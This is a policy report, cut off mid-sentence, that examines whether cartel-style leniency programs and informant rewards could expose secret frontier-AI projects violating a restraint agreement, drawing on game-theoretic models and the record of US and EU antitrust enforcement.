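# Leniency and Informant Rewards as Ways to Expose Secret AI Development

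## What are leniency and informant rewards, and what secret would they expose in AI?

Leniency programs and informant rewards encourage people who took part in secret wrongdoing, or saw it happen, to report it to authorities. Competition agencies waive penalties for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and financial regulators pay people who report fraud. If companies or states agreed to pause or limit work on the most capable AI systems, both methods might help expose any party that secretly continued.

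In this report, a *restraint agreement* is a binding rule, domestic or international, that pauses or limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). A *covert project* is AI development that continues in secret in violation of such a rule. The *verifier* is the body that checks compliance and receives reports. A *sanction* is the fine, prison term or other penalty imposed once the verifier or a court has proof of a violation.

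As of early December 2026, no restraint agreement is in force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American technology companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December. *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (New Vision, 2026) describes an agreement between the two governments to talk about AI incidents, but the agreement sets no limits on AI development. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

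### Why a party would cheat

Two companies that have agreed to slow down AI development face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, because it takes the lead if its rival keeps its word and avoids falling behind if its rival cheats. Yet both may end up worse off than if both had kept the agreement.

The AI companies appear to see their position in these terms. Their leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the former US Treasury official Connor Martin explains that the call may come to nothing because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't exploit the gap. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them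 another reason not to fall behind. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had complained in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formal model of the race between states. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. That country receives a payoff for developing it, and the other receives a payoff from adopting it later. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, the countries tend to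 accelerate. When the risks weigh more, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The countries can get stuck in a position where either would lose by changing course alone, though both would gain by changing together.

This model describes an open race, without states that sign a treaty and then secretly break it. It gives a reason why states might want a restraint agreement, but no estimate of how often they would break one. The temptation to race could well be stronger once an agreement is in place, because the same effort gains a longer lead when rivals have paused than when they are racing too. However, secrecy slows the work down, and a company can't easily sell an AI model that it had no right to train. It would have to pass the model off as a lawful one, use it internally, or save it until the pause ends. Difficulty selling the model would matter less to a state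 that wants a military advantage.

How much then depends on detection? Let G be what a covert project is worth to the party running it, over and above compliance, if nobody finds out. Let S be the sanction, and p the chance that the verifier learns of the project in time to stop it. The expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pS,

which is positive whenever p is below G/(G + S). Take a project worth $10 billion and a sanction of $20 billion: any chance of exposure above one in three makes cheating a losing bet. If the project is worth $100 billion and the sanction stays the same, the chance has to exceed five in six. (The numbers are invented, and a party that fears the technology itself would put G lower.) For companies with trillion-dollar valuations the larger figure for G is not far-fetched, and no court can collect a fine bigger than what the offender owns. That leaves p as the thing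 to work on. Timing matters as well, because a report that arrives after the project has succeeded can bring the sanction but can no longer take away the gain.

The honest parties have their own reason to care about p. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that it makes sense for a state to hold back only when it is reasonably sure its rival is held back too. On this view, weak detection lets a few cheats through and may also stop states from signing in the first place.

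*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the verifier's job into two parts. The first is to confirm that the computing work a party declares is what the party claims it to be. The second is to establish that no undeclared work exists, which means no unexplained use of known data centers, no hidden data centers and no large scattered collections of chips. Covert projects fall under the second part, at least if they use thousands of AI chips for several months, which is the scale the analysis covers.

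Baker and colleagues propose six methods for detecting secret AI development. Three rely on security features inside chips or devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programs need no new technology and have precedents, so they could be used much sooner. But the paper calls their effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on how many accomplices a project has and on their loyalty, which leniency and rewards are meant to weaken.

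### Pardon, payment and protection

*Leniency* is full or partial release from punishment for a participant in wrongdoing who reports it, usually the first to do so. Suppose three cement makers have fixed prices for years, and one of them admits its part to the US Department of Justice and hands over its records. If it is the first to come forward and cooperates fully, it escapes criminal prosecution, while the other two face fines and their managers may face prison.

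An *informant reward* is money or another benefit, such as asylum, for a person whose report exposes a violation. For example, an accountant who gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission original evidence of a fraud can collect 10 to 30 percent of the money the agency recovers if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The accountant need not have taken part in the fraud.

*Whistleblower protection* is legal protection against retaliation, and it may exist without any reward. If a listed American company fires an employee for reporting fraud against its shareholders, the employee can win back the job and lost wages under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but at best ends up roughly where he or she started.

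Leniency, rewards and whistleblower protection motivate different people. Leniency works only on the guilty, because innocent people have no punishment to avoid. A reward can attract anyone who knows something useful, including a contractor who only noticed an odd electricity bill. Protection offers no money, but it makes speaking less risky for people who already want to speak. It gives little incentive to people who are content with their situation.

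The same person may need leniency, a reward and protection. An engineer who helped to train a forbidden model has committed an offence, holds information that the verifier would pay for, and can expect to lose a well-paid job. It is unclear whether the verifier should pay such a person as well as pardon them, because a generous payment could encourage people to join a covert project in order to report it later. Proposals for AI treaties have so far tended to focus on protection. The *Summary* of a draft treaty against superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, lists safeguards and confidential channels for whistleblowers but neither payment nor pardon.

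Leniency also requires a penalty that can be reduced or waived. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the companies' September accord with the White House "morally binding". A company that skips its promised audit breaks its word and may get bad press, but a prosecutor has no penalty to waive in return for a confession. Informant rewards can work without penalties, as long as someone other than the offender funds them.

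### A cartel turned inside out

Leniency has its longest record against cartels, so the relevance of that record to AI depends largely on how closely a restraint agreement resembles a cartel. The resemblance is real but misleading. Cartel members agree to limit price cuts or output, the parties to a restraint agreement agree to limit AI development, and each party has a private reason to cheat.

But in a cartel the crime is the secret agreement itself, whereas under a restraint agreement the crime is secretly breaking it. When a cartel member breaks the agreement, by cutting prices or by confessing, customers benefit and the authorities are pleased. A restraint agreement is open and lawful, and the authorities want everyone to keep it.

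A company that keeps its word and reports a cheating rival therefore differs from a cartel member that confesses. It has done nothing wrong, so leniency offers it nothing. It also needs no encouragement to report a competitor that is getting ahead by cheating, but its difficulty is that it doesn't know about the cheating.

The people who do know are inside the covert project, and they are the proper counterpart of the cartel. They include the executives who approved the work and the engineers who carry it out. Less directly involved are the firms that supplied the chips, the cloud company that hosts the computation, the financiers, any officials who agreed to ignore the project, and partner firms that share in the results. An *insider* here means anyone whose work gives them knowledge of the project, whether or not they are guilty. The guilty share a secret that any of them could reveal,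 and a promise to pardon only the first to confess is meant to make each of them afraid of coming second. The parties to the restraint agreement face a dilemma that tempts them to break it, and the pardon would create an opposing dilemma that tempts the people who broke it to confess.

The comparison with cartels is imperfect even after this correction. Cartel members are separate firms with separate interests, and no one above them can order them to keep quiet, but most of the people inside a covert project may work for one employer, who pays them, decides how much each of them learns, and can watch for signs of disloyalty. Guilt also varies more among the people and firms involved in a covert project. A chip seller, for example, may have no idea what the buyer is doing. A pardon is then worthless to the seller, and only a reward or a duty to report could bring the information out.

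The stakes also differ. A price-fixing cartel takes money from its customers, and a court can order some of it back years later. MIRI believes superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, while Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely if they take enough care. Whichever view is right, a scheme that exposes offenders after ten years might succeed in the cement industry but be useless against secret AI development.

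A private deal among AI companies to slow down could itself look like a cartel, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Unless a statute or official exemption covered the deal, a company might in principle apply for leniency by reporting it.

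### One company, several companies, or a state

What an insider would have to report depends on the rule. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation with speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. A cap on training compute is a fairly clear line for an engineer to recognise, but it might take a senior researcher with a view of the whole program to tell whether the company has broken a speed limit.

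It matters even more who is doing the hiding, and there are three cases to keep apart.

A **company acting alone** hides a forbidden training run from a government that would punish it. No other developer is involved, so developers can't compete to confess first, and leniency has to reach individuals or suppliers who knowingly helped. But the government is not part of the offence, so it can use its whole legal system to back offers of pardon, payment and protection.

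**Several companies could collude.** A developer, a cloud provider and a chip seller might disguise a training run as ordinary customer work, or two developers might both cheat and cover for each other. This case comes closest to a cartel. Each firm can seek leniency as a firm and knows that the others can too, and no single employer controls everyone who could talk.

**A state may run or shield the project.** The work may take place in a military laboratory, or in a private company whose government knows about it and keeps quiet. The government that would otherwise pardon and pay the informant is then one of the offenders, and it may well treat a report to foreigners as treason. Any reward has to come from another state or an international body, and asylum may be worth more to the informant than cash. Arms-control thinkers faced this difficulty during the Cold War, when some proposed that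 citizens report on their own governments.

The group keeping the secret can change. A company might start a project alone, and its own government might then discover it and decide it is too valuable to stop. An engineer who had been thinking of confessing to the national prosecutor would then be confessing to a government that was complicit in the project.

People who want AI to slow down disagree about which of these cases deserves the most attention because they disagree about how long the slowdown must last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international deal. He reads Amodei as hoping to get most of the way with a domestic slowdown. If a domestic slowdown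 is enough, the offenders to worry about are companies, and their governments can make credible offers to informants. If Lifland is right, the verifier also has to learn about projects that a government is hiding. Washington and Beijing have so far set up a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, alongside the channel for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government has yet promised the other to refrain from anything that an informant could report.

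## How does leniency for the first to confess break up a secret group?

A cartel member that confesses gives up its share of future profits and provides the evidence against itself. Leniency can still make confessing more profitable than staying silent, but only if the terms are right. The first American leniency policy offered full immunity from prosecution, as its successor did, but achieved almost nothing in fifteen years.

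### The American policy

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, which prosecutes price-fixing as a crime, announced its first leniency policy in 1978. A company that reported its cartel before an investigation began could escape criminal prosecution, but prosecutors could still refuse. In *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (2004), Scott Hammond, who was then in charge of the Division's criminal enforcement, counted only one application a year under this policy, and it exposed no international cartels.

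*Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond 2000) describes three changes that the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division made to its leniency program in 1993. Leniency became automatic for a company that reports before an investigation begins and meets the conditions. It also became available after an investigation has opened. And when a company qualifies automatically, its directors, officers and employees escape prosecution too, provided they come forward with it and cooperate. Applications rose to more than one a month, according to the Department's *Status Report Corporate Leniency Program*. Because the Division had given up some of its discretion, it had to accept some applicants it would have preferred to prosecute.

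*7-3.000*, the antitrust chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, sets out the current leniency rules. "Type A" leniency is for a company that reports a cartel before the Antitrust Division has begun an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. "Type B" is for a company that reports later but is still the first to qualify. For Type B, the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict the company, and it must decide that leniency would not be unfair to others. Type B does not guarantee protection for the company's staff.

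Under either type, the company must confess as a company, cooperate throughout the investigation and do its best to compensate the victims. It must not have forced anyone to take part, and it must be clear that it did not lead or start the scheme. If a restraint agreement copied this last condition, the developer that started a covert project could not get leniency as a company, though its cloud provider might.

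An application has three steps:

1. **The marker.** A company that finds signs of a cartel can reserve first place before it knows the whole story. Its lawyer has to name the client, report some evidence of a criminal violation, and identify the industry precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available. While one company holds the marker, no other company can get one for the same conspiracy.
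2. **The conditional letter.** Once the company has supplied enough information, the Division grants leniency on condition that the company goes on to meet its obligations.
3. **The final letter.** This normally comes after the investigation and any prosecutions of the other members have ended.

The marker matters because a large company may take a long time to find out what its sales staff have been doing. Without a marker, it would have to choose between confessing to something it didn't yet understand and losing its place in line to a rival.

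In April 2022 the Division began requiring companies that seek leniency to report promptly after they discover the wrongdoing and to take steps to prevent a repeat (Department of Justice, *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*). Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, call these the first changes to the policy since 1993. A company that discovers a cartel and waits to see whether anyone else notices can now lose leniency. The promptness requirement also brings back a little of the old uncertainty, because somebody has to judge what counts as prompt.

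Wilts and Vasant (2025) reported in *US DOJ seeks to expand criminal antitrust initiatives* that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division was signalling further changes. But in May 2026 Daniel Glad, who now leads the Division's criminal enforcement, told an audience of antitrust lawyers that the Department's new policy on corporate crime had left antitrust leniency in place (*Old Crime, New Code*).

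### The European version

The European Commission can fine companies for price-fixing but cannot send anyone to prison. Its first leniency scheme, in 1996, reduced fines on a sliding scale (Motta and Polo, 2003, *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*). A firm that reported before an inquiry could expect a cut of 75 to 100 percent, and one that reported after an inquiry had opened but before it had produced enough evidence could expect 50 to 75 percent. Lesser help brought a cut of 10 to 50 percent. Hammond objected in 2000 that a company could not predict how large a cut it would get.

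By 2004, according to Hammond, the revised European scheme offered full immunity to the first firm to report and reductions of up to half to later firms. In the United States, later firms may also bargain for lower fines, but through plea agreements outside the leniency policy. European companies have used their scheme heavily. Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders*, reviewed the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2001 to 2012, which covered 101 products. For 55 of those products, one firm escaped its fine completely, and for 87, at least one firm got some reduction.

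Discounts for latecomers bring in more witnesses. They also make it less frightening to come second, which weakens the incentive to be first.

### When does confession pay?

Economists usually treat a cartel as a game that the same firms play period after period. Suppose each member earns a profit c per period. A member that secretly undercuts the others earns a larger, one-off profit d, after which the cartel collapses and everyone's profit falls to zero. In each period, the authorities have a probability a of convicting the members without a confession, and each convicted member pays a fine F. Conviction also ends the cartel for good, as in the model in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* (Chen and Harrington, 2007).

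The last parameter is the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar of profit next period. A patient member has a δ close to one.

Let V be the value of staying in the cartel. A loyal member gets c this period, less the expected fine aF. With probability 1 − a the cartel survives, and the member is then in the same position one period later. So

V = c − aF + δ(1 − a)V,

which rearranges to

V = (c − aF)/(1 − δ(1 − a)).

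Without leniency, a member that undercuts the others earns d − aF, because the authorities may still catch and fine it. With full leniency, it can undercut and confess in the same period, so it earns d and pays no fine. Leniency therefore raises the value of betrayal by aF.

With illustrative values of c = 10, d = 18, a = 0.1 and F = 40, betrayal is worth 14 without leniency and 18 with it. The outcome depends on how patient the members are.

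| δ | Value of staying (V) | Betrayal without leniency | Betrayal with full leniency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 14 | 18 | The cartel fails anyway |
| 0.7 | 16.2 | 14 | 18 | Leniency breaks the cartel |
| 0.9 | 31.6 | 14 | 18 | The cartel survives leniency |

With these numbers, leniency makes a difference only when δ is between about 0.63 and 0.74, so it breaks up only cartels that were already fairly unstable. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model, in which leniency does not deter sufficiently patient firms.

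According to Hammond, leniency requires severe sanctions, a real fear of detection, and predictable treatment for those who confess. In the model, weakening either of the first two lets the cartel survive. With δ still at 0.7, cutting the fine from 40 to 10 raises V to 24.3. Restoring the fine but cutting the chance of conviction from 10 percent to 1 percent raises V to 31.3, because a pardon is worth little to members who don't expect to be convicted.

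Leniency has to be highly predictable to work, because confessing makes conviction certain unless the pardon comes through. Suppose prosecutors grant leniency to half of those who ask. A member that undercuts and confesses then expects 18 − 20 = −2, far less than the 14 it would get by undercutting quietly. For leniency to break the cartel at δ = 0.7, the member has to be about 96 percent sure of getting it. This need for near certainty largely explains why the 1978 policy failed.

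### Paying the confessor

At δ = 0.9 a full pardon is not enough, and a member would also need a reward above about 13.6. The fine of 40 on one other member would cover that. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo developed the general case for such payments in *Divide et Impera*. Chen and Harrington report his result that an authority that cannot spend more than it collects can achieve the ideal outcome by giving the first firm that confesses all the fines levied on the others.

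Funding the reward from the other members' fines also keeps the group as a whole from profiting by staging a confession. If taxpayers funded it, the members might stage one and share the proceeds, but with fines, every dollar paid to one member comes from another. The scheme relies on the other members being able to pay.

Motta and Polo object that rewarding a firm for exposing a cartel it belonged to is generally "politically unfeasible". Neither the American nor the European leniency scheme offers such rewards. The objection may be weaker when the secret is more dangerous than price-fixing, but a government would still have to defend paying an offender.

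Covert AI projects probably need rewards more than cartels do. Much of the temptation to betray a cartel comes from d, the customers a firm can steal by undercutting its partners. An engineer or cloud company that exposes a forbidden training run wins no customers and at best keeps what it has earned so far. If d is therefore no larger than c, leniency alone fails even at δ = 0.7, and the reward must exceed 6.2, or 21.6 at δ = 0.9. These figures assume ordinary profits, but the gains from AI could be much larger.

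### The race to report

The analysis so far assumes that each member trusts the others and considers only whether it would gain by betraying them. Leniency also works by making members fear that someone else will confess first. Only one company can get leniency, and some have lost it by a matter of hours. Hammond describes an emergency meeting of five cartel members at which one is absent. The absent member may have missed a plane or may be talking to prosecutors, and the other four cannot tell which.

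To see how much this fear can matter, suppose the patient cartel from the example, with δ = 0.9, has two members, and one thinks there is a probability r that the other is about to undercut and confess.

- If the worried member stays loyal, it gets 31.6 when its partner is loyal too, and loses 40 when its partner confesses.
- If it undercuts and confesses, it gets 18 when its partner is loyal. When both confess, neither makes a profit and each has an even chance of being first, so the expected loss is 20.

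Confessing is the better choice once r exceeds about 40 percent. Suspicion alone can therefore break up a cartel that could resist leniency as long as its members trusted each other. Without leniency, the same suspicion would change nothing. A member whose partner undercuts it would lose its profit and face the usual expected fine of 4, and would do no better by undercutting too.

Suspicion grows because each member also has to consider how worried the other one is, but something has to start it. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program*, argue that members either race to apply or hardly use the program, depending on the chance of conviction without any confession.

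Marshall and colleagues interviewed American defense lawyers who had taken companies through the leniency process, and estimated that roughly 80 to 90 percent of applications come after an investigation has opened. Subpoenas typically reach all the members on the same day. Each company's lawyers call the Division to ask whether leniency is still available, start an internal inquiry and report to the board, knowing that the other companies' lawyers are doing the same. When a company discovers a cartel on its own, there is usually no race, and its board can weigh confessing against the chance that nobody will notice before the five-year time limit for prosecution runs out.

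In the best-known American case, as is more common, the confession came after an investigation had begun. The French company Rhône-Poulenc exposed a decade-old worldwide vitamin cartel in 1999 and paid no fine, while its partners Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF paid $500 million and $225 million. By then, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had been investigating the vitamin industry for more than two years and had already uncovered conspiracies in some of the smaller vitamin markets.

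Hoffmann-La Roche had also passed up an earlier chance to confess. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid, paid $14 million, and learned that the Division was investigating vitamins. Its executives denied knowing of a vitamin cartel and went on leading it, so a conviction and an open investigation evidently did not frighten them enough to confess.

This suggests that leniency makes other ways of detecting violations more effective but is a poor substitute for them. A verifier looking for covert AI projects would need an equivalent of the subpoena, such as an unexplained chip order or a lead from an intelligence agency. It could then tell everyone connected with the suspected project, on the same day, that one pardon was available.

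### Confession after an investigation opens

Motta and Polo use a model to explain why the authorities should still offer leniency at that stage. In the model, an authority with a limited budget divides its effort between reviewing industries and building cases against the firms it suspects. The firms decide in advance whether they will all keep quiet if a review begins, or all confess and pay a reduced fine. One firm's evidence is enough to convict them all.

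A reduced fine gives a firm more reason to confess once an investigation has begun. In the worked example, a firm that nobody suspects has an expected fine of 4. A 75 percent discount would leave it with a certain fine of 10, so it does better to stay silent. If an investigation raises the chance of conviction to one half, the expected fine becomes 20 and the same discount is attractive. Motta and Polo conclude that leniency has no effect in their model if it is limited to firms that confess before an investigation begins.

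That last result depends on an assumption about how a firm betrays its partners. Emons notes that in Motta and Polo's model, a firm that defects and reports makes no profit in that period, so its only gain is avoiding the fine. Most later models follow Spagnolo and let the firm undercut its partners before reporting, as the worked example does. With this assumption, Emons finds that leniency before an investigation does reduce collusion among impatient firms, though extending it to firms under investigation works even better.

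Economists also disagree about whether only the first firm should benefit. In an earlier version of their model, Motta and Polo found it better to reward every firm that cooperates. Emons cites work by Zhijun Chen and Patrick Rey that favours rewarding only the first firm, because this makes a planned joint confession less appealing.

### Racing one's own employees

A company that runs a covert project alone may still have to race its own staff to confess. Since 1994 the Antitrust Division has offered leniency to individuals who report a cartel on their own behalf before an investigation begins. Hammond gives the example of a secretary who has passed on calls and draft price lists for a price-fixing executive, and who tells the company's lawyer about it during a compliance check. If the company then delays, the secretary may get scared and go to the Division, or the executive may do so after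 being fired, and either report could leave the company without leniency.

Few individuals apply for leniency compared with companies. Hammond thinks the individual policy is valuable mainly because it frightens companies into applying, and it can do so only where employees themselves risk prison. If a restraint agreement punished companies but not people, an engineer would have no penalty to avoid by confessing, and the employer would have less reason to confess quickly.

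The Division began offering cash rewards to informants in July 2025, which gives employees who face no punishment a reason to report before their company does. Glad argues that a company can now lose its chance of leniency while its general counsel is still scheduling meetings. He adds that when firms fix prices through software, the potential informants include the engineers who built the tool and the data scientists who chose its training inputs, a much larger group than the few executives who ran a traditional cartel.

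### How leniency can backfire

The most obvious danger of leniency is that it lowers the penalty for crime. Motta and Polo show how a cartel could make confession part of its plan. Its members collude until a review begins, all confess, pay the reduced fines as a running cost, compete for a while and then collude again. Motta and Polo still favour leniency when the authority has too little money to stop cartels from forming, because confessions interrupt the collusion and free investigators for other cases. But leniency stops working if the authority has so little money that it can't credibly threaten a conviction. A verifier that could seize the chips might be better able than a competition agency to prevent a restart.

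In Emons's model, firms choose how many markets to rig, and a plan to confess can also lead them to rig more. Without leniency, firms may hold back because a larger conspiracy is easier to prove. With leniency, when investigations are unlikely, firms plan to confess as soon as one opens. Ease of proof then no longer matters to them, so they rig every market.

Partial leniency also risks making collusion easier. Chen and Harrington simulated a cartel whose price changes affect both its profits and its chance of detection. Full leniency always made collusion harder, but partial leniency sometimes made it easier than no leniency at all. They count the American program as partial because it waives criminal penalties but still requires the successful applicant to compensate its customers. Congress reduced that burden in 2004 by sparing cooperative applicants the usual triple damages.

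The worked example suggests one way leniency could hold a cartel together. In the impatient cartel with δ = 0.5, staying is worth 10.9 and undercutting is worth 14, so the cartel normally fails. Now suppose the first firm to confess gets a 75 percent discount on its fine. A firm that undercuts and confesses first gets 18 − 10 = 8. If it undercuts and keeps quiet, its angry or frightened partner may use the discount and confess first, leaving it with 18 − 40 = −22. Both outcomes are worse than the 10.9 from staying, so each firm stays loyal.

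Leniency can also draw effort away from other investigations. Most models treat the chance of conviction without a confession as fixed, but Harrington and Chang make it the product of three things: the chance that the authority hears of a cartel, the share of reported cartels it investigates, and the share of those cases it wins. The share it wins falls as its staff take on more cases. If confessions take up much of the staff's time, members of other cartels have less to fear and less reason to confess. In the worked example, halving the chance of conviction from 10 to 5 percent raises V at δ = 0.7 from 16.2 to 23.9, and the cartel that leniency had broken up becomes stable again.

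In *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, an earlier version of this work, Harrington and Chang (2012) find that leniency raises the number of cartels when penalties are low and cases that begin with a confession take as much work to prosecute as others. It lowers the number when those cases need little work, or when enforcement was very weak to begin with. The effect can also differ between industries, because the race to confess does the most damage to unstable cartels. Stable cartels mainly fear ordinary detection, and may last longer if leniency weakens it.

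The concern that leniency applications can overwhelm an authority has some basis in practice. Harrington and Chang quote a 2007 account of the European Commission's cartel office, which had about 60 staff and 50 cartels on its books and was struggling to cope with applications. In their model, the number of applications is also a poor measure of a program's success. A program can attract many applicants while cartels multiply, or attract none because it has stopped cartels from forming. Hammond's figures on the surge in applications after 1993 therefore don't show whether leniency reduced the number of cartels.

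Linking leniency across offences creates a final risk. Since 1999, a policy called Amnesty Plus has let a company that missed leniency for one product earn a lower fine by reporting a cartel in another. If the company hides the second cartel and the Division finds it, prosecutors can seek a heavier sentence. The policy seems effective. Hammond said in 2004 that more than half of the Division's investigations into over 50 suspected international cartels had begun with leads from a separate market.

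Marshall and colleagues show that links between cartels can also protect them. Firms that fix the price of a valuable product may have an incentive to set up a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor one. If one firm then confesses to the valuable cartel, its partner has a reason to confess to the minor one, where the first firm would face penalties. Two AI developers that shared a forbidden training run could do something similar by committing a smaller violation together, so that neither could report the training run without being reported for the smaller violation.

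## Have leniency programs reduced the number of cartels?

The models make conflicting predictions about whether leniency reduces the number of cartels, so the question needs evidence. Hammond said in 2000 that leniency had exposed more international cartels over the previous five years than the Justice Department's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. He may well have been right, but he counted only the cartels that prosecutors caught, so his comparison doesn't show whether the total number fell.

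### Counting cartels that nobody has found

Harrington and Chang (2009) explain in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that researchers observe only the cartels that authorities discover. A rise in discoveries may mean that detection has improved or that there are more cartels to detect.

One partial solution is to look at how discoveries change over time. Suppose a country has 100 secret cartels, and none ends on its own. Each year the authorities find 10 percent of them and 10 new ones form, so the total stays at 100. The table shows what would happen in four invented cases after the country introduces leniency.

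| Effect of leniency | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries per year in the long run | Secret cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection doubles, 10 new cartels a year | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Detection doubles, 6 new cartels a year | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Detection doubles, 15 new cartels a year | 20 | 15 | 75 |
| Detection unchanged, 15 new cartels a year | 10 | 15 | 150 |

In the long run, authorities discover cartels as fast as new ones form. A jump in discoveries soon after a leniency program begins therefore points to better detection, and a later fall below the pre-program level suggests that fewer cartels are forming.

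*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) applied a more sophisticated model of this kind to every criminal charge that the Justice Department brought against cartels between 1985 and 2005. *Heterogeneous Penalties and Private Information* (Marvão, 2014) summarises the result: discoveries rose after the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level. This matches the second row of the table, and Miller concluded that the data are consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

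This is probably the best evidence from real cartels that leniency prevents some from forming. But it comes from one reform in one country. Harrington and Chang list new penalty guidelines and more aggressive enforcement among the other changes in cartel policy. Discoveries would also fall if the remaining cartels became better at hiding, or if prosecutors turned to other work.

### Europe before and after 2002

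The European Commission's first leniency scheme, from 1996, produced less encouraging results. *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) examined 61 cartels that the Commission fined between 1990 and 2003, and found no increase in the number of cartels discovered. Investigations did become about a year and a half shorter under the scheme, and fines rose, so confessions apparently gave the Commission better evidence.

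He also did not find that the discovered cartels had lasted longer, which is another sign of better detection that economists look for. If detection improves, fragile cartels should break up at once, leaving mostly durable ones to discover. The average lifespan of discovered cartels should therefore rise at first, and fall later as the stronger threat of detection shortens the lives of the durable ones too.

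Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, objects that Brenner had no theoretical reason for treating the first three years of the scheme as the short run. Zhou instead separated cartels that began before a reform from those that began after it, and studied the revised European scheme of 2002. In a sample of 126 cartels, the lifespan of discovered cartels rose soon after the revision, which suggests that detection improved. The test of long-run deterrence was much weaker, because only five of the European cartels had formed after the revision and Zhou had to rely on 40 American ones. The European data therefore provide little evidence about whether fewer cartels formed.

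The main difference between the two schemes was that the new one, from February 2002, guaranteed full immunity to the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, calculates that the share of detected cartels for which the Commission had received an application before it began investigating was only 24 percent under the old scheme and nearly tripled under the new one.

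Other things may have changed when leniency programs were introduced. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023) note in *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* that European schemes took effect in all member states at once, so researchers usually have no similar country without a program for comparison.

### Profits and mergers

*The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (Dong, Massa and Zaldokas, 2019) avoids part of the counting problem by looking at profit margins. If a leniency law breaks up secret cartels, their members' margins should shrink, even if no authority ever learns that the cartels existed. Countries adopted these laws at different times between 1990 and 2012, which allows comparisons between early and late adopters. Gross margins fell in firms affected by the new laws.

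However, those firms also merged more often, and the mergers harmed businesses further down the supply chain. Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2019), in *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions*, found a related response in some of the 63 countries they studied, where firms bought more minority stakes in domestic competitors in the year that leniency was introduced. A firm that owns part of its rival has less reason to undercut it, so such a stake may partly substitute for a cartel without a secret agreement.

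Parties to a covert AI project could adapt in a similar way. A developer worried that its cloud provider might confess could buy the provider or build its own data center. That would leave fewer separate firms able to seek a pardon, so the verifier would depend more on individual employees.

### Cartels in the laboratory

Economists have also created cartels in laboratories, where they can observe every one. Students act as firms and are paid according to their profits. The researchers randomly assign students to different rules, so they can attribute differences in behaviour to the rules with some confidence.

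In an experiment published by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten in 2007, participants competed in groups of three to sell an identical product, and each group played only once. Before setting prices, the members could talk for up to ten minutes, but doing so put them at risk of a fine of 10 percent of their revenue. In some groups, a member who reported the conversation could have the fine reduced, and prices in those groups were lower than under fines alone.

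The effect on the number of cartels is less clear. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, describe it as significant deterrence, but Hinloopen and colleagues do not list the fall in cartels as statistically significant. Cartels formed more often when members who reported received a share of the others' fines than when there were only fines.

A game played only once may overstate how well leniency works, because members who betray each other never have to deal with each other again. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, therefore put 156 students in 52 groups of three and kept each group together for at least 20 rounds. In each round, the students chose prices between 101 and 110, and the lowest price won the whole market. A group could discuss prices only if all three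 members agreed to do so.

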